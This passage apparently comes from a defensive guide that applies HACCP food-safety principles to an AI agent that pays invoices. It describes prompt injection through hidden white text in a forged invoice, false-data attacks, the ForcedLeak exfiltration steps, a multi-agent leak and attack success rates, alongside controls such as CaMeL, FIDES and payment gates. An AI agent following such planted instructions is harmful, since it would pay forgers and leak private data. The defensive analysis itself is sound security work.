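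There are two reasons not to rely on that 0.2 percent. It was measured on a standard set of attacks, and adaptive attacks have beaten trained models that did well on such sets. GPT-5.2 was also much worse at resisting attacks that used false data, 49.1 percent of which succeeded. Training teaches a model to stick to the user's task, but false data can make an agent pay Harlow's invoice into the wrong account while still doing that task.

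### Typed fields, fixed rules and missing tools

The remaining controls are meant to work after an attacker has fooled the model. OpenAI's guidance for companies requires authorization and policy controls to remain effective "when agents are mistaken or misaligned".

The simplest control is typed extraction. A model reads the invoice but may return only certain fields, such as a supplier chosen from a list, an amount as a number and a due date. Software can enforce the format by blocking any token that would break it as the model writes. A date field can't hold an instruction to change Harlow's bank details. Costa and colleagues rank types by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries the least, a choice from a list somewhat more, and free text has no limit. If the developer adds a free-text field for "notes", the instruction in the white line can get through again.

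A type says nothing about truth. The forger's account number has the right number of digits, so it passes.

Another control is ordinary software that checks each of the model's tool calls against fixed rules before it reaches the tool. The rules might limit payments to approved accounts and cap each payment at the amount on a purchase order. In Choi and colleagues' test, Progent, the rule-based system that did well against adaptive attacks, reduced the success rate of false-data attacks from 49.1 to 22.2 percent. The agent completed 81.4 percent of its ordinary tasks with Progent and 86.5 percent without it. The rules worked when they covered the detail that the attacker had falsified, but it is hard to write rules that cover every detail an attacker might falsify.

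The company can also remove a capability. If the agent has no tool for changing bank details, no invoice can make it change them. This is harder for an agent that works directly on someone's computer, because it has access to so much. Sophos, a security company, describes a program called nono that blocks access to chosen files when the agent starts and keeps passwords and keys out of the agent's memory. The model cannot override these limits. Many agents instead run their tools in an isolated container, which the documentation for one agent, OpenClaw, describes as "not a perfect security boundary".

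### CaMeL

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, combines several of these controls. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025, building on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works.

The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but nothing from outside, and writes a short program for the whole task. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and answers questions about it, but has no tools. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It also tags every value with its source and who may read it.

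Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay the new invoice from Harlow Paper.

1. The planning model writes a program that reads the attachment, asks the quarantined model for the account number and the amount, and schedules the payment.
2. The interpreter fetches the text of the invoice and stores it under a name, such as `invoice`. The planning model never sees the text itself.
3. The quarantined model reads everything, including the white line. It cannot change Harlow's record, because it has no tools. The worst it can do is return a wrong value.
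4. The interpreter stores the forger's account number with a tag showing that it came from the email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a model extracts a recipient's address from an email and the address keeps its untrusted tag.
5. Before the payment goes out, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's rules. If a rule forbids untrusted account numbers, the interpreter refuses the payment.

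Nikolaou and colleagues write a rule of this kind in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events:

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"AG" means "at every point on every path", and "tainted" means that the value depends on an untrusted source. The agent must therefore never send money if either the recipient or the amount is tainted.

This rule stops the forgery completely, but it would also stop every genuine invoice, because genuine amounts arrive by email too. The company could tell the planning model to take the account number from Harlow's record instead, which works here because the employee named Harlow. If she had asked the agent to pay "today's invoices", the agent would have to look up each record under a name it found in an invoice, so the account number would depend on untrusted text and inherit its tag. The company would need an exception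 for accounts on an approved list, and another for amounts that match a purchase order. The list and the purchase orders would then provide the protection against false data.

CaMeL fixes the plan in advance, but if the plan contains branches, untrusted text can determine which one the agent takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that the text cannot add branches, though an existing one may be enough for the forger. If the planning model has written "if the supplier has changed banks, update the record", the forger's line of white text only has to get the quarantined model to answer that the supplier has changed banks.

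Branches can also leak secrets. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of a plan that sends the number 1 if the quarantined model gives one answer and 0 if it gives another. The number doesn't come from private data, so it isn't tagged as private, but whoever receives it learns which answer the model gave. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tracks this kind of influence.

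*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that CaMeL needs its own interpreter and accepts only part of the Python programming language. The interpreter checks each rule only when the agent is about to call a tool, so a long job can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to find some of these failures sooner. It converts the program into a map of every path the agent could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes it to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan before the agent has called any tool. Rules about actual values, such as a maximum payment, can be checked only when the agent runs.

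### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, also uses labels and a quarantined model. The main difference from CaMeL is that FIDES's planning model chooses one step at a time and can see results from trusted sources. It can therefore change course during a task, which CaMeL's planning model cannot do.

Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either was, and only people who could read both may read it. Suppose the company and Harlow may read Harlow's prices, while the company and a rival supplier, Brandt, may read Brandt's. For anything based on both:

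{company, Harlow} ∩ {company, Brandt} = {company}

FIDES can therefore block any email to Harlow that draws on Brandt's prices. This controls the S5 hazard of revealing one supplier's terms to another.

The forged invoice goes through FIDES as follows.

1. The planning model calls the tool that reads the attachment. FIDES labels the text untrusted and hides it, giving the planning model only the name of a variable.
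2. The planning model asks the quarantined model for the account number and the amount. The answers come back as two more hidden variables, both untrusted.
3. The planning model calls the payment tool and passes it the two variables without seeing what is in them.
4. FIDES checks the call. The planning model has read nothing untrusted, so its decision to pay counts as trusted.

For the payment tool in AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues used a rule that checked the decision to pay but not the account number or the amount. Under that rule, FIDES would ignore the white line but still pay the forger. Costa and colleagues note that a company can also require these values to be trusted. The invoice agent would then have the same problem as with CaMeL, because it could not take the amount even from a genuine invoice.

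The planning model can also open a hidden variable and read the invoice itself, and the white line might then fool it. But once the model opens the variable, FIDES treats the model's whole context as untrusted and blocks any payment or change to the record. This stops the forger, but it would also block payment to a genuine supplier whose invoice the model had read this way.

As a compromise, the company may let the planning model receive very short answers from the quarantined model, such as a "yes" or "no" on whether an email contains an invoice. A single bit is too small to hold an instruction, but a forger could still make the answer wrong.

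Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that sorts problem reports on GitHub. One report contains instructions to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. The agent can read the file, but FIDES then labels the agent's context private and blocks the comment. Developers can also set a tool to refuse any untrusted input, which would stop the false account number.

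By default, this release treats unlabeled tools as trusted. If the invoice agent's developer forgets to label the tool that fetches supplier records at S3, an account number that a forger planted last month will come back as trusted. Microsoft has asked users whether it should reverse this default.

### Security and completed tasks

The table shows how often false-data attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2 in Choi and colleagues' tests. Planted instructions almost never worked against any of these agents, so the false-data attacks show the differences between the agents much better.

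| Control | What it does | Attacks that succeeded (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Relies on the model's training | 49.1 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Screens inputs | 50.0 |
| AlignmentCheck | Has a model judge whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4 |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then has separate agents carry out the steps | 40.7 |
| Random field names | Adds a code that attackers cannot guess to the names of genuine fields | 28.7 |
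| CaMeL without rules | Separates planning from reading | 25.0 |
| CaMeL, normal mode | Also checks where values came from | 23.1 |
| Progent | Checks tool calls against rules | 22.2 |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Also tracks the influence of branches | 0 |

Choi and colleagues found that a bug kept CaMeL's normal mode from doing much better than CaMeL without rules. When the quarantined model extracted a value from untrusted text, the software dropped the value's tag, so the rules no longer applied to it. A company using this version could have written the right rule for payments and still paid the forger, and only a test with forged invoices would have exposed the bug.

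Strict mode stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5 percent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 percent with no extra defense. With random field names, the agent still completed 83.3 percent. Attacks got past the random field names mostly by adding a false entry to a list, such as an extra transaction that the agent then included in a total.

FIDES shows a similar tradeoff. Costa and colleagues found that no AgentDojo attack succeeded with FIDES's rules on, by their own count after removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged. With the rules off, 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the planning model from opening hidden text and acting on it. A system that hides untrusted text therefore also needs a check before the agent acts.

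The table below shows the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them. The banking tasks are the closest to the invoice agent's work.

| Agent | GPT-4o (percent) | o1 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 98.8 | 96.2 |
| Same rules as FIDES, but no hidden variables | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| FIDES | 52.5 | 56.2 |

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons like this are unfair to the protected agents, because a sensible company would require a person to approve each payment an undefended agent made. They therefore counted only the AgentDojo tasks that an agent finished without needing anyone's approval. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3 percent of tasks this way and FIDES finished 50.1 percent. A new version called Prudentia, which tells the planning model the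 rules so that it can take them into account, finished 59.1 percent. Several of these researchers also built FIDES, but their argument is sound for any company that would otherwise check every payment by hand.

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated websites. No attack succeeded against Prudentia, while attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and the site. But the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and the agent could do both without reading what anyone else had written. To pay an invoice, an agent has to read text that someone else wrote.

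The loss of completed tasks may shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to groups of agents and found that the loss tended to be smaller with more capable models, and was modest with the strongest ones. All the models in these tests are now at least several months behind the best, so a company would have to measure the loss for itself.

### Instructions the agent has to follow

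*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets out a principle behind many of these designs: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper argues that general-purpose agents built on current language models probably can't offer reliable guarantees, and recommends deliberately limiting what agents can do.

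Taken literally, the principle would prevent the invoice agent from doing its job, because an invoice is an outsider's request for money and is supposed to lead to a payment. Other ordinary documents also contain instructions. A supplier may ask the company to pay in three installments, or offer 2 percent off for payment within ten days. Costa and colleagues classed 44 percent of AgentDojo's banking tasks as ones whose correct actions depend on what the agent reads. Many of these tasks require the agent to open a file and follow its instructions. FIDES is designed to block many of them, because an attacker also wants the agent to follow instructions in a file.

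A genuine letter about a change of bank and the forger's line of white text contain the same request. The model cannot tell from the text whether Harlow sent it, so the company has to find out some other way.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to spot agents with this problem. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
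- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. A person must approve its actions, or the company must have "another reliable means of validation".

The invoice agent has all three. The company could restrict it to email from known suppliers, but that would not help if a forger had taken over Harlow's mailbox. Without access to supplier records, the agent could not tell whom to pay. The most practical choice is to limit what it can change, by letting it prepare payments that a person or another system must validate. Meta warns that the rule does not cover ordinary mistakes by the agent, and that a person may approve a request without reading it. The rule helps the company decide whether an agent needs a gate, but the company still has to work out what the gate should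 check.

### Critical control points for the invoice agent

The most important gate for this agent is the one on payments. It can be a short piece of ordinary software that runs at S6, outside the model, and it never reads the email or the model's reasons. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate looks up the supplier's approved account rather than relying on a number from the agent. It also checks that the amount matches an open purchase order and that nobody has already paid the invoice. If any check fails, it holds the payment.

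The newer Codex decision tree can then show which steps are critical. The table applies it to the hazards on the company's list, assuming that the agent can no longer change bank details directly and may only send staff a proposed change.

| Step | Possible control | Would a later step stop the harm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: receive email | Accept mail only from known suppliers | Yes, the gates at S6 | Control point |
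| S2: extract text | Filter for injections and return typed fields | Yes, the gates at S6 | Control point |
| S3: retrieve record and policy | Label the record and keep one current copy of the policy | Yes for bank details, because the payment gate looks up the account itself | Control point; a prerequisite program covers the policy |
| S4: search the web | Let only a quarantined model read the pages | Yes, the gates at S6 | Control point |
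| S5: choose an action | Use a resistant model and separate planning from reading | Yes, the gates at S6 | Control point |
| S6: schedule a payment | Payment gate | No | **Critical control point** |
| S6: change bank details | Staff call the supplier on a number they already have | No, because later payments rely on the result | **Critical control point** |
| S6: send an email | Check the recipient against the labels on the contents | No | **Critical control point** |
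| S7: write to memory | Keep bank details out of the notes | Yes, the gates at S6 in the next run | Control point |

The filter at S2 is a control point but not a critical one, because if it fails, later controls ensure that the company loses only some time. Suppose the filter misses the white line and the model follows the instruction in it. The agent proposes a change to Harlow's record, and a member of staff calls Harlow, which knows nothing about the change. The agent also proposes a payment to the forger, and the gate holds it because the account is not on the approved list.

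Suppose the filter works perfectly and the payment gate fails. The forger sends a second invoice with no white line, just his own account number under Harlow's name, so the filter has no instruction to find. If the agent uses the number on the invoice, the forger gets the money. The company controls no step after the payment gate, so the gate is critical however good the filter is.

The filter is still worth having if it doesn't block too many genuine invoices. It would save staff some of the phone calls and alert them that somebody is trying to defraud the company. If the company had no payment gate, the decision tree would give a different answer, because the filter and the model's training would be the only protection. With about half of the false-data attacks succeeding against GPT-5.2, those two controls would not reduce the hazard to an acceptable level. The team would have to change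 the process, most likely by adding a gate.

The payment gate also controls some hazards that involve no attacker. If the software at S2 misreads an amount, the figure will not match the order. If the payment tool reports an error after sending the money, the gate will detect that the company has already paid. But the gate would not keep Brandt's prices out of an email to Harlow, so the email check has to be a separate critical control point. The labels in FIDES would suit that check, provided someone has labeled each supplier's records correctly.

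### Candidates for a kill step

Filters, markers and training are not kill steps. Like the acid treatment of raw beef, they only reduce the hazard.

Separating planning from reading is the best candidate for a critical control point against planted instructions. A planted line of white text never reaches a model that can call a tool, so its wording makes no difference. If the plan has no branch that the line could trigger, the line cannot change what the agent does. Unlike pasteurization, which kills bacteria, separation leaves the line intact in a variable, and it becomes dangerous again if other software treats it as trusted.

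Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They asked the first agent to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants. It got the data from a second agent, which ran a database where the researchers had planted an instruction. Both agents handled the text safely. The first agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent that sent messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it messaged Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

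The fix was to pass instructions and data between agents separately. On a benchmark of such systems, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. The invoice agent's memory could create the same problem. If a later run reads the notes from S7 as part of its trusted instructions, any invoice content in them becomes trusted too. Separation is therefore a kill step only if it covers every place the text might go next.

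Removing a tool is more dependable, because an agent with no means of changing bank details cannot change them in any run. This works only for tools the company can do without, just as the space program could exclude only foods it didn't need.

No control that reads the invoice comes close to a kill step for a false account number, because nothing in the text distinguishes the forger's number from a real one. The payment gate works more like a metal detector on a packing line, which rejects packages that fail but destroys nothing. The gate can reject every account that is not on the approved list, but its reliability depends on that list being correct.

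## Critical limits and what can be measured

The company has identified three critical control points for its invoice agent, all at S6, where the agent pays a supplier, changes a supplier's bank details or sends an email. HACCP's third principle is to set a critical limit for each point, so that anyone watching the step can tell whether it is under control.

NACMCF defines a critical limit as a maximum or minimum value that a plant must meet to control the hazard at a given step. The value can be a temperature, a time, an acidity or a smell, as long as staff can check it while the line is running and scientific evidence links it to the hazard. It usually stands in for something that staff can't see. Dairies, for example, judge pasteurized milk by how hot it got and for how long, because testing it for surviving bacteria would be slow and might miss them.

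### Time and temperature

In NACMCF's example of frozen cooked beef patties, the team decided that the inside of every patty must reach the equivalent of 155°F (68°C) for 16 seconds. To choose that figure, the team needed to know roughly how many dangerous bacteria the raw patties contain, how well those bacteria survive heat, what affects how a patty heats, and which part heats most slowly.

A plant that must cook patties to a minimum internal temperature could measure the temperature inside them as they leave the oven. It could instead set limits on the oven's temperature and humidity, the belt's speed, and the patties' thickness and ingredients, after showing that patties made within those limits always get hot enough.

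The second plant's limits are easier to monitor but less directly tied to the hazard. Belt speed is a proxy for cooking time, which is a proxy for how many bacteria are killed. NACMCF therefore expects the validation of cooking to include both a scientific reason why this much heat kills enough bacteria and studies confirming that the oven delivers that heat to each patty. If the plant switched to thicker patties and monitored only belt speed, the speed could stay within its limit while the middles of the patties were undercooked.

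### Log reduction and the juice standard

Food scientists measure how much of a hazard a step removes on a logarithmic scale:

log reduction = log₁₀(bacteria before ÷ bacteria after)

A treatment that reduces a million bacteria to ten achieves a 5-log reduction. The log scale suits heat treatment because, at a constant temperature, heat kills a roughly constant fraction of the surviving bacteria in each interval. If the first three seconds kill 90 percent, the next three seconds kill about 90 percent of the rest, and 15 seconds give a 5-log reduction. A laboratory can therefore measure the first few reductions and estimate the later ones, for which too few bacteria survive to count easily.

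The FDA's juice rule, which probably prevented several hundred illnesses a year, requires a 5-log (100,000-fold) reduction in the "pertinent microorganism". Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations* (2001) explains that this is the most resistant dangerous microbe likely to occur in the juice. A treatment that kills enough of that microbe should also kill enough of the less resistant ones. The producer must achieve the whole reduction in one plant, just before or after final packaging, so a grower's 2-log wash followed by a bottler's 3-log treatment doesn't meet the requirement.

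Citrus producers may treat the surface of the fruit instead of the juice, but this works only if the bacteria are on the outside. The FDA could not rule out that some get inside, so it requires these producers to keep testing the finished juice for *E. coli*. If two tests in any seven are positive, the producer must switch to another treatment, such as pasteurization, and check its records for failures to follow the plan. The producer corrects any it finds. If staff did follow the plan, the plan is inadequate and the producer must validate the treatment again.

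### Filters on the same scale

An attack success rate converts to this scale. A filter that blocks 99 percent of attacks achieves a 2-log reduction, and one that blocks 99.999 percent achieves a 5-log reduction. The last column of the table shows the probability that at least one of 100 attacks gets through, assuming that each has the same chance of success and that the results are independent.

| Attacks blocked (percent) | Log reduction | Chance that at least one of 100 succeeds (percent) |
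|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | Over 99.9 |
| 99 | 2 | 63 |
| 99.9 | 3 | 10 |
| 99.99 | 4 | 1 |
| 99.999 | 5 | 0.1 |

If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a filter that blocks 99 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63.

A log reduction shows how safe something is only if the starting number is known. A beef plant can estimate how many bacteria its raw meat contains and can buy cleaner meat. The invoice company can't limit how many forged invoices arrive. If it receives ten forgeries a month and its filter blocks 99 percent, about one gets through every ten months. If a forger automates the work and sends 1,000 in a night, about ten get through that night.

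Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests of an older Claude model by the security firm Gray Swan, in which one strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. The formula predicts a success rate of 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent. Some targets were probably much harder to attack than others, so further attempts on them achieved little. Making 100 attempts still raised the success rate about thirteenfold.

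Independence matters even more when a company combines two filters. Suppose each blocks 99 percent of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, the second blocks 99 percent of what the first misses, and one attack in 10,000 gets through, a 4-log reduction. If both miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing and the reduction is still 2-log. If the second catches half of what the first misses, the reduction is 2.3-log. Filters trained on similar examples probably miss similar attacks, and a determined attacker will look for wording that gets past both. The company should therefore test the two together instead of adding their log reductions.

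### Published success rates

AI developers differ in how much they publish about prompt injection. In June 2026 VentureBeat compared their safety documents. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.8 on four kinds of task and, for some of them, shown how attackers' success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks that arrived through connections to other services. Google gave no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

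Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1 has the most detailed figures from autumn 2026. It includes results with and without Anthropic's safeguards against injection. One safeguard inspects tool results before the model acts on them. In the browser test, a second safeguard also blocked tool calls that looked dangerous.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts allowed per scenario | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
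|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% | Not reported |
| The same benchmark | 15 | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker, same 40 scenarios | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Controlling a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
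| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None |

The benchmark figures show how often an attacker succeeds at least once within the attempts allowed. The other rows give the share of all attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. A system can have a serious weakness even if few attempts succeed. In the first coding test with safeguards on, about one attempt in 50 succeeded, but an attacker who kept trying succeeded in almost half the scenarios.

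Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was 4.8 percent after 15 attempts.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks and 97.13 percent of indirect ones. If these are the shares of attacks that failed, the reductions are 4-log and about 1.5-log. The invoice agent mainly needs protection against indirect attacks, for which the result is much worse. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for the previous generation.

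In the Gray Swan benchmark results in Anthropic's card, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate among other developers' models, at 9.2 percent after 15 attempts. Most of the others had rates between 24 and 53 percent. Gray Swan tested these models through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards.

These rates aren't suitable for ranking the developers, because the tests used different attacks and numbers of attempts. Even for one model, the success rate can vary widely with the kind of task. In an earlier article, VentureBeat reported that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, 17.8 percent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1 percent. When attackers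 had 200 attempts per scenario against Fable 5.1, they succeeded far more often in coding than in controlling a computer. On the Gray Swan benchmark the order was reversed, with success rates after 15 attempts of 0.3 percent in coding and 4.1 percent in controlling a computer.

### Why heat is more predictable

An attack success rate depends on the attacker, so it is risky to treat it like the effect of heat. Gray Swan tested two coding attackers on the same 40 scenarios, having trained the second for longer and on a wider range of attacks. Against Claude Opus 5 without safeguards, the success rate was 2.68 percent for the first attacker and 90.93 percent for the second. On a base-10 log scale, the model's protection fell from about 1.6 to 0.04. Of the four Claude models tested, Opus 5 ranked second best against the first attacker and worst against the second.

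Anthropic considers the stronger attacker more of a stress test than a forecast. Gray Swan trained it on the scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually knows the target system less well and risks detection with every failed attempt. It is therefore reasonable to be cautious about the size of the numbers. But attacks on AI agents have no equivalent of the most resistant microbe in the juice rule, so a company can't test against the worst attack and assume that the rest are easier to stop.

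The tests also show that one safeguard can weaken another. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like hacking, Anthropic's software may pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the harder coding test this happened to about 64 percent of requests, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but these had not triggered the hacking safeguard and may have contained milder attacks. A company choosing Fable 5.1 for its resistance to injection would need the attack success rate for the whole service, including Opus 4.8.

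Published results can also become outdated because the test changes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0 percent success rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. In the later Fable 5.1 card, the figure was 4.8 percent. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the reported results and changed which general safeguards were on during the test.

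### How many tests are enough

Food companies that test finished products face a similar problem when contamination is rare. *Current testing is not advancing food safety* (Stier, 2013) gives the number of samples needed for a 95 percent chance of finding a pathogen.

| Share of product contaminated (percent) | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 60 |
| 1 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 3,000 |

A plant that takes 60 samples from a batch with 0.1 percent contamination has about a 6 percent chance of finding it, since 1 − 0.999⁶⁰ is about 0.06. The calculation assumes contamination is spread randomly, but in food it tends to be uneven. Stier adds that a company can learn very little about the batch from a negative result unless it chose its samples by a statistical plan.

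If an agent resists all n independent attacks in a test, the true success rate of such attacks is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the success rate p, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one attack in 100,000 would succeed, a company would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

In the browser test of Fable 5.1 with safeguards, no attack succeeded in 1,100 attempts, but the true success rate could still be as high as 0.27 percent, or about a 2.6-log reduction. This bound assumes the attempts were independent, and Anthropic made ten in each of 110 scenarios. If attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 110 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises to about 2.7 percent.

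A company can run many more tests on an agent than on food, because testing doesn't use up the agent. Even 300,000 runs might be affordable with a cheap model. However, they would show a low success rate only for attacks like those tested. OpenAI makes a similar point about its alignment tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings."

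### Limits on rates and conditions

NACMCF separates the criterion for cooking, such as a 5-log reduction in salmonella, from the critical limits, which are the times and temperatures that achieve it. An attack success rate resembles the criterion. It describes the results of many attempts, so it can't be measured from a single payment. The company can use it to compare filters or decide whether to buy one, but staff need something else to check during operation.

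A limit on a filter's score, such as "score below 0.5", would be easy to monitor because the software scores each email, but it would lack a sound scientific basis. An attacker can write an email that scores low and still works.

A condition such as "no payment to an account taken from an untrusted source" is more useful because it has a yes-or-no answer for every payment, however an attacker words the email. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly similarly distinguishes the open-ended problem of recognizing a disguised instruction from checking whether a payment exceeds a fixed amount, which has a definite answer.

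In the article's sample rules, a procurement agent may approve invoices of up to $50,000 from approved vendors, and a person must review anything above $10,000. These rules would reject a mistaken payment of $1.2 million but let through the forged $4,800 invoice from Harlow Paper, because Harlow is an approved vendor and the amount is small. The rules are easy to check but miss this hazard, so the company also needs one that covers the account number.

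Some decisions can't be reduced to such a condition. Whether an email is an attempt at fraud is a matter of judgment, and the O'Reilly article recommends limiting the possible damage instead, through reversible actions and human review. A company may have no usable critical limit for an agent that mainly makes judgments like this.

### ForcedLeak

A system can also keep meeting a condition that no longer provides protection. In September 2025, the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for AI agents that work with customer records. The flaw's severity score was 9.4 out of 10. O'Reilly's account describes how the attack worked.

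1. The attacker filled in a company's public contact form for potential customers and put instructions in the description field.
2. The text stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to process that entry.
3. The agent did what the employee had asked but also followed the hidden instructions, sending customer data to an outside server.
4. The server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses, so the security controls let the data through.

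The domain's registration had expired, and the researchers had bought the domain for about five dollars. Every transfer went to an approved address, as required, but after the registration lapsed, being on the approved list no longer meant that an address was safe. The same problem occurs with the thicker beef patties, where the belt speed stays within its limit but no longer ensures that the meat is cooked.

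The invoice agent's list of approved accounts could become outdated in the same way, for example if a supplier closes an account or sells part of its business. The company therefore needs limits on both how long an approval remains valid and which accounts the agent may pay.

### Limits for the invoice agent

The table gives possible limits for the three critical control points. Each limit has to hold for every payment, change or email. If the software can't check a limit, for example because the list of accounts is unavailable, it should treat that limit as broken.

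| Critical control point | Critical limit | What the limit is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule a payment | The account number exactly matches the approved one for that supplier | Payment to a forger's account |
| Schedule a payment | Staff confirmed the account with the supplier within the past 12 months | Payment to an approved account that is out of date |
| Schedule a payment | The amount is no more than the unpaid balance of a matching purchase order | An inflated or misread amount |
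| Schedule a payment | No completed or pending payment exists for the same invoice | A second payment after a false error message |
| Change bank details | A member of staff confirmed the change with the supplier, using a phone number that had been on file for at least 90 days before the request | A forged account in the supplier's record |
| Send an email | Every recipient may read every record used in the email, and unlabeled records count as private to the company | One supplier's terms reaching another |
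| Send an email | The email contains no links or images added by the model | Private data hidden in a web address |

The 90-day rule addresses a weakness in the phone check. A forger could first ask the company to update Harlow's phone number, wait a week and then send the new bank details. Staff would call the number on file and reach the forger. For the same reason, the agent shouldn't be able to change phone numbers by itself.

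The periods of 90 days and 12 months are judgments, with much less science behind them than the limit of 155°F for 16 seconds. A forger could get around the 90-day limit by waiting 91 days. The company should record why it chose each period and shorten it if its own experience shows that it is too long. The company may also set what NACMCF calls operational limits, which serve purposes other than safety, such as a daily spending cap to manage cash. Breaking an operational limit would not by itself mean that a payment was unsafe.

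The company can validate the payment limits in two parts, as a plant does with an oven. It first checks the reasoning behind the limits. If Harlow really confirmed the account and the payment matches it exactly, the money should go to Harlow regardless of what the email contained. The company then tests whether the gate enforces the limits. The bug in CaMeL that dropped the tags on extracted values shows why this testing is necessary. The tests should include account numbers with one wrong digit, suppliers with similar names, expired approvals and repeated invoices.

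The gate is ordinary software that compares a few fixed fields, so several hundred well-chosen tests of it could give more assurance than sending the model thousands of forged emails. The company would have to repeat the tests after changing the gate or the payment system, but not just because a new style of injection appeared, since the gate never reads the email.

The phone calls are harder to validate because people make them. Suppose suppliers change banks 40 times a year and staff handle every case correctly. By the 3/n rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7.5 percent. The company could add rehearsals with fake requests, but it would need 300 cases without a mistake to lower the upper bound to 1 percent, and staff might learn to recognize the rehearsals.

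## Monitoring and corrective action when a limit is broken

HACCP's fourth and fifth principles, monitoring and corrective action, are meant to prevent lapses like the one at the New Jersey cannery, where the deer hunters cut the cooking short and nobody held the soup back.

### Monitoring a retort and a payment gate

NACMCF defines monitoring as a planned sequence of observations or measurements that shows whether a critical control point is under control and leaves an accurate record. In canning, an instrument continuously charts the temperature and time in the retort, so the plant can see before the cans leave whether the temperature dropped too low or the cooking ended too soon. If either happened, the plant holds everything from that retort until it decides what to do with it.

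A plant can check some steps only occasionally, and the longer it waits between checks, the more food it has to hold after a bad result. In an example from FSIS's *Guidebook for Preparation of HACCP Plans*, a plant checks its cooking temperature every hour and, after a bad result, holds the food made since the last good check. If it checked only once a shift, it would have to hold the whole shift's production.

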